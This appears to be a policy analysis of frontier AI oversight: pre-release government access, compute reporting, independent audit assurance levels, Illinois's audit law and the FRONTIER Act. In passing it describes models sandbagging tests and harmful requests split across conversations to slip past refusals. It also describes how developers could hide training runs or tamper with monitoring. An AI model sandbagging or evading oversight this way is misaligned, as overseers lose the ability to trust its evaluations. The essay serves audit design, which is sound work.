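Officials who can test a model need not rely entirely on the developer's account of it. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to make a frontier model available to the National Security Agency's AI Security Center at least 21 days before putting it on the market, including the weights and the software needed to run it. The bill defines frontier models by what they can do, and a new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests to decide which models qualify. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could also test the model against their own systems before its release.

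The agency would give the developer only non-binding advice and could not stop a release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the bill doesn't provide for testing that overruns the 21 days or for disputes about the results. The firm thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

The penalty for withholding access is at least $100,000 for each day the model stays available without the agency's guidance. But the attorney general must first give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and provide access, so a company could skip the advance notice, comply only after the warning and avoid the fine. If it had published the model's weights, withdrawing the model would not recover copies already downloaded.

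President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the Federal Register (2026) published in June, makes government access to AI models voluntary. The order deals only with models' hacking ability. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, and they help the government choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

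The order says that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have done so without statutory authority. In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the resulting framework voluntary in name only. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, worries that major developers might decline to take part. Both could be right, since an informal scheme can put heavy pressure on the companies officials are watching and miss the others.

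Pre-release access also does little about internal use. The table compares the schemes on this point.

| Scheme | What triggers it | When officials hear | Who receives it | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Commerce rule (never final) | Training run above 10^26 operations, or a large cluster | Quarterly, up to six months ahead | Bureau of Industry and Security | Covered |
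| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training above 10^25 operations | Notice within two weeks; full report by market launch | European Commission's AI Office | Unclear |
| ARI proposal | 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training | Quarterly, and four business days after a material change | A federal regulator | Covered |
| Secure AI Act (bill) | Dangerous capabilities | 21 days before market launch | National Security Agency | Probably not covered |
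| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Federal agencies, including the National Security Agency | Only if the developer volunteers them |

### Checking developers against cloud providers

A developer that wanted to hide a training run could leave it out of its report. The 2024 rule offered a partial check because it also applied to the owners of computing clusters. Executive Order 14110 had called for reports of each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Many developers rent their computing, so officials would often have had reports about the same machines from two companies.

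A cluster that only just meets the threshold, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a 90-day quarter. If the developer renting it reported a single run of 10^26 operations, officials would know that about two-thirds of the likely capacity had gone to something else. The explanation might be ordinary, such as serving customers or running small experiments, but officials would know to ask how that capacity was used. If the developer reported nothing, officials could ask the cloud provider who had rented the cluster.

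Reports from cloud providers are a weaker check when the developer owns the cluster. KSL's *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers* lists the top providers as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Google trains frontier models on its own machines. A company could also spread its work over several smaller clusters that each fall below the threshold. Total capacity doesn't show what the machines did, so officials would also need rental records, electricity data or logs from the chips, and they would have to agree on how to count operations. Reporting by cloud providers makes it riskier for a developer to lie about its compute by a large amount, but it wouldn't expose a modest misstatement.

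### Who would read the reports

Critics doubt that agencies have the staff to use the reports they receive. Khan writes that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise, but that the agencies that would need to combine them lack usable arrangements for clearances and data sharing. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear how agencies will pay for parts of it.

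Supporters reply that there are few companies to watch. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs and thinks that at this scale government assessors could be faster and more independent than private ones. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that Congress provide at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates models. That is less than 0.2% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing for 2026.

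More money would help the government review confidential reports, but the hard part is judging what they contain. A few analysts could read quarterly reports from five companies. Judging whether a company has tested its models well enough for biological weapons risks takes biologists who have security clearances and understand AI models, and the companies want to hire those people too. If a reporting law took effect before the government had hired them, the government would receive reports it couldn't properly assess. Those reports would still be useful to investigators after an accident, but much less useful than an early warning.

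### What the public would learn

Confidential reports don't inform voters, customers or outside scientists. They must trust officials to read the reports and act on them, with no way to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on faith in institutions.

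The order's history supports the critics. The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished in mid-October and could not establish which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. A group of senators had asked for a clear public framework in a letter that the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) released on 4 August. De Mooy wants fixed time limits on reviews and a rule that lets the developer release its model when time runs out.

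These complaints are mostly about secret rules. A government can keep a company's test results confidential while publishing who must report, what they must report, how long review lasts and what officials may do with the answers. The 2024 proposal did most of this. Anyone could read and comment on its thresholds and deadlines, although nobody outside government would have seen the companies' answers. ARI's public summaries would disclose more.

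Confidential filing can also make published documents more reliable. Khan observes that under OpenAI's proposal a company would write its own transparency report and decide what to redact. She proposes that the company file the unredacted version with a regulator, who could check whether the public version was complete. California's law doesn't require such a filing.

When the office that receives the reports can also block a model, a company may expect a frank account of a dangerous test result to delay its product. That gives it a reason to test less or to describe the result mildly. ARI would protect truthful disclosures from penalties, but it also wants officials to have emergency power to halt a dangerous model, and they could hardly ignore a report that revealed one. Legislators can reduce this conflict by publishing the criteria for stopping a release, but they can't remove it without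 giving up the government's power to act on the reports.

### The risk of theft

The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers. The harm from a breach would depend on what the government held. Someone who stole ARI's quarterly figures would learn how far each company had automated its research, which a rival would value but could not use to build a weapon. Losing the answers to the 2024 rule's questions would have been more dangerous, because they would have described how each company protected its weights. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

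The Secure AI Act carries the greatest risk, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. Developers already have to defend the weights against foreign intelligence services. The National Security Agency has more experience of that than most companies, but every additional copy gives thieves another chance. Officials could avoid holding a copy by testing the model on the developer's machines. The bill requires access to the weights but doesn't say where, so an amendment could specify the location. On-site testing would make the agency depend more on the developer, which would control the machines and could observe the tests.

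## The case for independent audits and what an auditor would do

Companies could give confidential material to independent auditors instead of officials. Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for such audits. They argue that publication alone can't justify trust in a frontier developer, because many details that matter for safety should stay secret and most readers couldn't interpret them.

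Brundage and colleagues also expect public information to become less useful as AI advances, partly because developers may keep their most dangerous systems private. When several models work together on a hard problem, the final answer shows less about how they reached it. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and someone who sees only the answers would struggle to notice.

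A developer's own staff can see much more than outsiders can. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that an internal audit team, alongside outside evaluation, could give boards and regulators more confidence in a company's safety controls. Brundage and colleagues don't consider such a team independent enough on its own, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about self-certification. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much authority that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

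Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025) that every kind of assessment involves a tradeoff between access and credibility. Insiders know the most but have a stake in the result, while outsiders are easier to believe but usually see little. Brundage and colleagues want to give outsiders nearly as much access as insiders have.

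### Why audit the company as well as the model

Most outside testing covers a single model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a true finding from such a test can still mislead people about the company, and they describe four ways this happens.

The system an auditor tests may not be representative of the others the developer runs. A developer runs many systems at once, including experimental versions, custom versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit could correctly find that the main chatbot is well controlled and still miss a riskier model that the company's engineers use every day.

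The system may also change after the test, even if the model's weights stay the same. A company can connect the model to a new tool, loosen a filter, or send some users' questions to a different model. Because of these changes, called configuration drift, a system that passed an audit in March may behave differently in April.

A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request in one conversation but do the same work if someone splits it into innocent-looking steps across several conversations. Strong controls can also keep the risk low when the model itself is worrying.

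Finally, a company may protect its public service with good passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring but leave the servers that store its model weights poorly defended. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Auditors would need interviews to learn who wrote a document, and under what pressure, before relying on it. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which the California and New York laws leave out. Auditors would also judge the company against outside standards, not only its own claims.

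This argument about the limits of testing one model is convincing, but not every audit has to cover the whole company. A hospital that buys one product mainly needs to know about that product. Brundage and colleagues accept narrower audits as long as the auditor explains how the part examined relates to the rest of the company.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how certain an auditor can be of their conclusions. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible. Audits at the two lower levels mainly catch mistakes, while those at the two higher levels are meant to catch deliberate deception as well.

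The levels differ partly in how much of a model the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning or some of its internal activity. White-box access includes the weights and the full design. Auditors may also need outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, logs and company documents.

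| Level | Duration | Main access | Example of a conclusion | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; signed company statements | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Already possible |
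| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; compute records; records of decisions; interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027 |
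| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several separate audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

To see how the levels differ, suppose a developer claims that it has done no undisclosed training run of more than 10^26 operations.

An AAL-1 auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, tries to get past the safeguards, reads the documents provided and interviews a few key people. This can reveal abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. The audit misses abilities that take more skill to draw out, and it can't show whether staff follow the paperwork. For the claim about training runs, the auditor has a signed statement from the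 company and almost nothing to check it against, so the auditor could report only that the company made the statement. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this wouldn't count as an audit in some other professions. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares AAL-1 to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use.

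At AAL-2 the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence. It reruns some of the company's tests, examines the model with all its safeguards removed, and looks for sandbagging. It also uses statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the one customers get, and compares release checklists with what employees say happened. These methods can expose negligence, cherry-picked results, and broken procedures in the areas examined. But the auditor assumes those areas are typical and that the company isn't actively lying.

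An AAL-2 auditor also sees records of how the company used its compute. If the company accidentally left a large run out of these records, the totals might not add up, and the auditor would ask why. But a company that wanted to hide the run could record it as several hundred small experiments. An auditor who sampled twenty logs might see some of the false ones and notice nothing unusual. Brundage and colleagues therefore list undisclosed training runs among what AAL-2 can't detect.

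AAL-3 would make this trick much harder. The lead auditor would stay for years, review major decisions as the company made them, and be able to investigate any system. Compute accounting would cover all the company's known chips, and each major use of them would need records that are hard to forge. If the accounting worked, the auditor could report that the company had done no undisclosed run above the agreed size. The company could still deceive the auditor by tampering with the monitoring equipment. Brundage and colleagues say that someone who expected the company to take every chance to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

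AAL-4 is for readers such as a government checking whether a rival country is keeping an AI agreement. Chips would sign records of what they ran, and auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Inspectors would arrive unannounced, and employees could earn rewards for reporting unaccounted-for compute. Several teams would verify the results separately, so fooling one team would not be enough. An audit like this should find even fairly small hidden runs, although a new method of evasion could still defeat it.

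The forecast for AAL-2 looks optimistic. It predicted when such audits would become possible, and it depended on investment in confidentiality procedures and standard methods. AAL-2 audits may have been feasible by mid-2026, but they had not become normal practice. In December 2026 the companies that had signed the White House accord were only just agreeing to hire auditors, with no deadline for results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that no public or private institution has evaluated frontier models at scale. The dates for the higher levels assumed that large investments would begin soon, and in January Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with existing methods.

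They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An audit at either level could not confirm that a company had done no hidden training runs. A law requiring AAL-2 audits would make companies more careful and their safety claims more accurate, but lawmakers shouldn't expect it to expose a well-planned deception.

### Letting auditors in without leaking secrets

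Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. The simplest way to protect a developer's information is to have AI auditors work at its offices, or on laptops it supplies and monitors, under contracts that make the auditors liable for leaks. In company mergers, a "clean team" studies confidential data but takes no part in decisions where knowing that data would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could likewise bar people who had read one developer's training methods from advising another.

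The developer could also divide its secrets among several auditors, so that no one person could leak everything. But the problems that Brundage and colleagues most want to find often lie in the connections between parts of a company. An auditor who studied only the public product and another who studied only the servers might both report good results and miss a weakness in how the two connect. A lead auditor therefore needs to see the specialists' findings, even if not all the underlying secrets.

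Sealed hardware could reduce the need to trust people. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested PySyft, a framework from OpenMined, inside secure enclaves (sealed areas) on Nvidia H100 chips. The tests used only small models that were not in commercial service. Enclaves suit tests that the auditor can define in advance. They would be much less useful for interviews or for following up an odd remark in meeting minutes.

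Auditors need to keep their test questions secret from developers, who could otherwise train their models to pass. Brundage and colleagues propose that developers promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors could also plant distinctive pieces of text among the questions, then check whether later models had learned them. Tests run on a developer's own machines are hard to hide from it, so an on-site audit might need a separate testing environment that the developer can't observe.

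### How often to audit

A yearly audit would suit some parts of a company but be too infrequent for others. Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency to how fast each part changes. Safety culture and the chain of responsibility change slowly, so auditors could study them in depth once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would track changes in the live product's settings or behavior.

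Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as a particular model version with particular safeguards. If one of those conditions changed materially, the certificate would be suspended until the auditor had reviewed the change. For example, if a developer replaced its filter for cyberattack requests, customers would know that the old test results might no longer apply.

Deciding what counts as a material change is difficult. If every small update triggered a review, auditors would never finish, and customers would learn to ignore the warnings. If the threshold were high, ten small changes could together make a system much riskier without any one of them triggering a review. A sensible rule would compare the current system with the one the auditor last examined, not just with the previous version. Brundage and colleagues say there is no agreement yet on where to set the threshold.

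### When a company refuses access

If a developer refuses without good reason to show auditors something, such as how it stores its model weights, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditors count that against the company. Otherwise, the company with the worst security would have the most to gain by refusing. They also call for a fair process to settle disputes.

*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* points out that if assessors mark companies down for secrecy, their ratings no longer represent their best estimate of the risk, and companies can more easily dismiss the assessors as ignorant. For example, AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers' safety practices, initially gave Google a poor score for security because the company disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind, who were in a position to know more about Google's security than AI Lab Watch did,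 said this made the ratings less credible.

Under the financial auditing standards that Brundage and colleagues cite as a precedent for drawing adverse inferences, an auditor who can't get enough evidence may qualify the opinion or decline to give one. This seems better than drawing an adverse inference. An AI auditor could report that the developer withheld its storage records without good reason, and that the audit therefore gives no assurance about the security of its weights. The report would be accurate and embarrassing, and the company's staff couldn't dismiss it as a bad guess. It would change the company's behavior only if regulators or customers treated a missing opinion as a failure.

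### The industry's narrower version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, proposes a more modest role for outsiders. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as something developers may arrange "where appropriate" to complement their internal safety work. It explicitly leaves out broader auditing and regulatory compliance. In the Forum's account, outsiders can confirm a developer's work, test a model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

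An assessor who is asked to confirm the developer's work might rerun its tests, which is most useful when a model has scored just below a danger threshold. Rerunning a bad test repeats its errors, so the assessor might also ask whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or just skill at puzzles. The assessor might also check whether the developer's conclusions follow from its results, or whether it has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum acknowledges that perfect replication may be impossible because models don't give the same answer every time, and that documents describe how safeguards should work rather than how they perform under stress.

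OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a similar practice. Since GPT-4, the company has supported outside groups that use their own methods to test early versions of its models before release. This can reveal dangers that internal teams missed. Brundage and colleagues agree that outside testing helps, and report that government testers in the US and UK have found problems that developers fixed before release.

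The main disagreement is over who decides what to examine. Under the Forum's approach, the developer chooses when to involve outsiders and how deeply they investigate. The developer gives them only the information they need and protects its training data and weights. An assessor invited to test the main chatbot on those terms could not discover a riskier internal model, let alone a hidden training run. At AAL-3, by contrast, the auditor could examine any system or decision.

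The Forum has good reasons for caution. There are few qualified assessors, and because the field lacks technical standards, two of them may study the same model in ways that can't be compared. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that detailed, generally accepted criteria for these audits don't exist yet. Without good criteria, a company-wide audit could produce an impressive report that establishes little, and Bogen warns that vague terms already allow "checkbox compliance". The Forum's version is a reasonable way for a developer to improve its own testing, but it gives a skeptical outsider much less reason to trust the developer, because the developer still decides which questions to ask.

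### Private auditors or government inspectors

Brundage and colleagues want private organizations to do most of the auditing and governments to supervise them. They argue that private auditors can pay more, hire specialists faster and adapt sooner to new models. Dividing the work would also keep any one institution from holding too much power over AI and make politically motivated investigations less likely.

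The US government's conduct in mid-2026 supports the worry about power. De Mooy notes that its export controls shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days while officials were developing the framework for pre-release access without published criteria or a clear legal basis. A company may hesitate to object to an unfair inspection if the administration inspecting it can also stop its sales.

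The argument from expertise is weaker. By Brundage and colleagues' own figures, two of the best-known private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, had roughly 21 to 50 and 15 to 20 employees respectively. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so a government can build a capable team if it spends the money. Its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers too small for systematic assessment. Private auditors may have an advantage in the United States, but that is partly because Congress has spent so little.

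Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo and other organizations that could expect to do some of this auditing. Their claims about the limits of government may still be right, but their affiliations are a reason to check those claims against the British example.

Government inspectors can also use classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, and they don't need the company's business. A private auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to go easy on it. As precedents for auditors who work permanently inside a company, Brundage and colleagues cite the supervision of major banks and nuclear plants, where the inspectors are government employees. They also expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.

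Public supervision is meant to guard against weak private audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to inspect financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could pay higher salaries than the government does. It would set standards, subject to the government's final approval. It could also repeat an audit to see whether a second team reached the same conclusion, and revoke an auditor's accreditation. The supervisors would need much of the same expertise as the auditors, so this arrangement would reduce the government's hiring problem but not eliminate it.

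Third Way wants mandatory vetting before release, by either the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation or licensed private verifiers. The Council on Foreign Relations' article suggests pairing institutions such as RAND, which has experience with classified research, with groups that know civil rights law. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that mandatory private verification would draw engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers into a new profession, but says most of the experts now work at the AI companies. That makes hiring a problem for both government and private auditors, because their staff would often come from the companies they are supposed to examine.

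An auditor's legal right to enter a company may matter more than who employs the auditor. The UK institute has skilled staff and public money, yet Anthropic could still leave it out of testing Mythos 5.1. A company could similarly exclude a private auditor that had only a contract by not renewing it.

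## Audit requirements in laws and bills

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The auditors will have a legal right to see company records, whereas outside testers elsewhere can see them only if the company agrees. Bills in Congress and the California legislature would go further, and they differ most in what they require the auditor to judge.

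Suppose a developer's safety framework allows it to release any model that correctly answers fewer than half of a set of expert questions about growing dangerous viruses. A compliance auditor checks whether the company gave the model those questions, marked the answers properly and acted on the score. An adequacy assessor also judges whether the questions are hard enough, whether half is a sensible limit, and what would protect the public if the model were more capable than its score suggested. A compliance audit mostly requires records and interviews, while an adequacy assessment requires virologists and an organization willing to tell a company that its plan is bad.

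Illinois requires only a compliance audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require a compliance audit for every large developer and add an adequacy assessment for the very largest. California's ASSURE Act would put state-assigned evaluators inside the companies and let the state halt a model's training.

### The Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Much of it repeats the California and New York laws, but it also requires an annual audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond those laws. The audit requirement applies to the same large frontier developers that California covers.

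The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring people who understand frontier model safety, but doesn't need a license. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although the field hasn't yet agreed on any for AI safety.

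The audit covers more than the safety framework. The auditor reports on compliance with a whole section of the law, which also requires the company to publish transparency reports, send summaries of internal-use risks to the state, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found that a system card had misdescribed a test would therefore have grounds to report it, even if the company had followed its framework.

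The provisions on access are weaker. The law entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It doesn't mention employees or computer systems, so a company could argue that the auditor has no right to interview its engineers or run a model. An auditor who only reads documents will struggle to tell whether anyone follows them. The company may also ban note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on its premises.

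The auditor's report states whether the company has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the information they reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Officials also get the redacted copy but have no clear legal right to the full report. The attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties, may therefore have to decide whether to do so without seeing the most important passages.

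The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that the framework and audit duties begin a year later. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor from 2028, but the law sets no date by which the auditor must finish, so a company that hired its first auditor in December 2028 might not publish a report until well into 2029. By then, the auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord could have been working for two years.

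A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An unfavorable audit has no automatic consequence. If the auditor finds that the company broke its framework, the attorney general can sue over the breach, and the auditor's report would save the state much of the work of proving it.

OpenAI backed the bill and an industry trade group opposed it, according to da Costa in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. Under the act, if a federal law required equivalent audits and incident reports, Illinois could designate that law, and companies could then meet the state's requirements by complying with it.

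### Two tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released in June.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers above a threshold of 10^26 operations by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. Anthropic's 2025 revenue alone, $4.6 billion, nearly reached the higher revenue threshold. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so xAI could qualify through SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites.

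Because a company must meet both tests, one that spent $30 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would avoid the adequacy assessment. A research company with no revenue would avoid both reviews, whatever it spent. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a developer that keeps its best models for internal use earns nothing from them directly. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise any of the thresholds but not lower them. Yet the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider better algorithms, which let a company build an equally capable model with less compute and so would justify a lower compute threshold.

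Both tiers would undergo an annual compliance audit. The drafters took much of the audit clause's wording from the Illinois law, but the federal auditor would check only compliance with the framework, so the audit would not necessarily catch a misleading system card. However, the auditor would get access to personnel and systems as well as documents. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder for a company to pass by promising very little. The audit clause would give officials only a redacted report, but the bill's general rule on redactions would give the Under Secretary a full copy.

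### What the licensed assessor does

A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would continuously assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, for internal use as well as public release. It could request unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The company could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. This is similar to how financial auditors treat refused access.

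The IVO decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. Each report leads to a fixed exchange:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. It sets out any weaknesses and the corrections needed, and the lead assessor certifies that it omits nothing material.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the corrections.
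3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the Under Secretary its framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Sending the report to both at once prevents the company from holding back a bad finding or deciding how to present it to the government. The public would see the original findings, but the bill doesn't require the company to publish the IVO's later opinion on its response. If officials think a redaction hides too much, they can ask the Under Secretary to review it.

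A company that refused access or failed to respond could owe up to $1 million a day, but it would not clearly owe anything if it responded on time and then left the problem unfixed. The Under Secretary could close this gap because the bill calls for rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, though companies would certainly contest how far those rules could go.

If new information shows that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment, for example after a serious incident.

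The IVO can't stop a model itself, but if it determines that inadequate safeguards have created an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary then decides whether to suspend development, release or internal use. A provisional order can last up to 45 days, and the Secretary can follow it with a 90-day final order, renewable on a fresh finding. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. Auditors have never had this route to a shutdown before.

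The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Once the first IVO with room for a client was licensed, developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO. The first report could take up to six more months, so the public could wait two years or more for it. The bill sets no deadline for granting that first license, so if no applicant qualified, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin.

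### Losing a license

An applicant for a license submits a plan describing its tests and methods and shows that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must find every part of the plan "adequate to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses meet the bill's safety standard. No applicant could meet that condition if it were read literally, because an IVO can't install the safeguards it recommends.

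The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license if:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading, or the IVO departs from it in a way that seriously impairs its work
- a material change compromises its independence from the industry
- new technology makes its methods obsolete
- it breaks its other duties under the bill
- a model it verified fails the safety standard

As an exception to the last ground, the IVO keeps its license if it identified the weakness, recommended adequate corrections, and can show that the company's failure to make them caused the problem. This protection is reasonable, but it gives an IVO a strong reason to report every weakness it can think of. A report with 200 recommendations might protect the license better than one with five, but be much less useful to the company or the government. The rules for assessments could reduce this problem by requiring the IVO to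 rank its findings and state which ones it considers essential.

The threat of losing the license matters because victims could rarely sue. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from willful misconduct. Without some protection, few organizations would accept the work, since a single judgment could bankrupt them. Under the bill, an IVO that was merely careless could lose its license and its business, but it would not have to pay damages for the catastrophe. It is much less certain whether the license and the conflict-of-interest rules would keep an IVO honest when the client is paying it.

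### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO judges whether safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. This is sensible because a limit on risk alone would be the same for a model that cures diseases as for one that writes advertisements.

Applying it to a model that is very good at biology shows the difficulty. Suppose an IVO estimates that the model will save 20,000 lives by speeding up drug development, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, so the benefits outweigh the risk and the safeguards pass. The table compares this with a slightly worse estimate and with an extra safeguard that checks the identity of everyone who uses the biology features but puts off some legitimate researchers. The figures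 are invented.

| | Expected lives saved | Chance of pandemic | Expected deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Pass |
| Worse estimate of the risk | 20,000 | 1 in 400 | 25,000 | Fail |
| First estimate, with identity checks | 19,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | Pass |

Nobody can measure the difference between a 1-in-1,000 and a 1-in-400 chance of an event that has never happened. The IVO would therefore be guessing when it chose between pass and fail, and an honest team could easily choose either. A drug regulator also weighs benefits against risks, but it has trial results to work from. Most of a drug's risk also falls on the patients who stand to benefit, whereas most of the people killed in a pandemic would never have used the model.

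The identity checks show a worse problem, because it would remain even if the IVO had perfect estimates. The checks would lead to 1,000 deaths and prevent 9,000. But the model passes without them, so the IVO could not call them necessary under the bill. Since the standard compares totals, a more useful model needs fewer safeguards to pass. It's hard to believe the drafters meant to let a company skip a safeguard that prevents far more deaths than it causes, just because the company's product is valuable.

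The bill also leaves open whose benefits count. An IVO might include the company's profits, or credit the model with all the lives it saves even if a rival's safer model could save them too. The 72-hour referral applies only when the model fails the standard, so an IVO that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have no duty to refer it if the expected benefits were large enough.

Congress could fix most of this by adding a condition that a company adopt any safeguard whose reduction in risk clearly exceeds its cost. An IVO can often judge whether identity checks would help without knowing the exact chance of a pandemic. Whether a company should pass or fail would still be uncertain, but that uncertainty would matter less.

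### Evaluators inside the company

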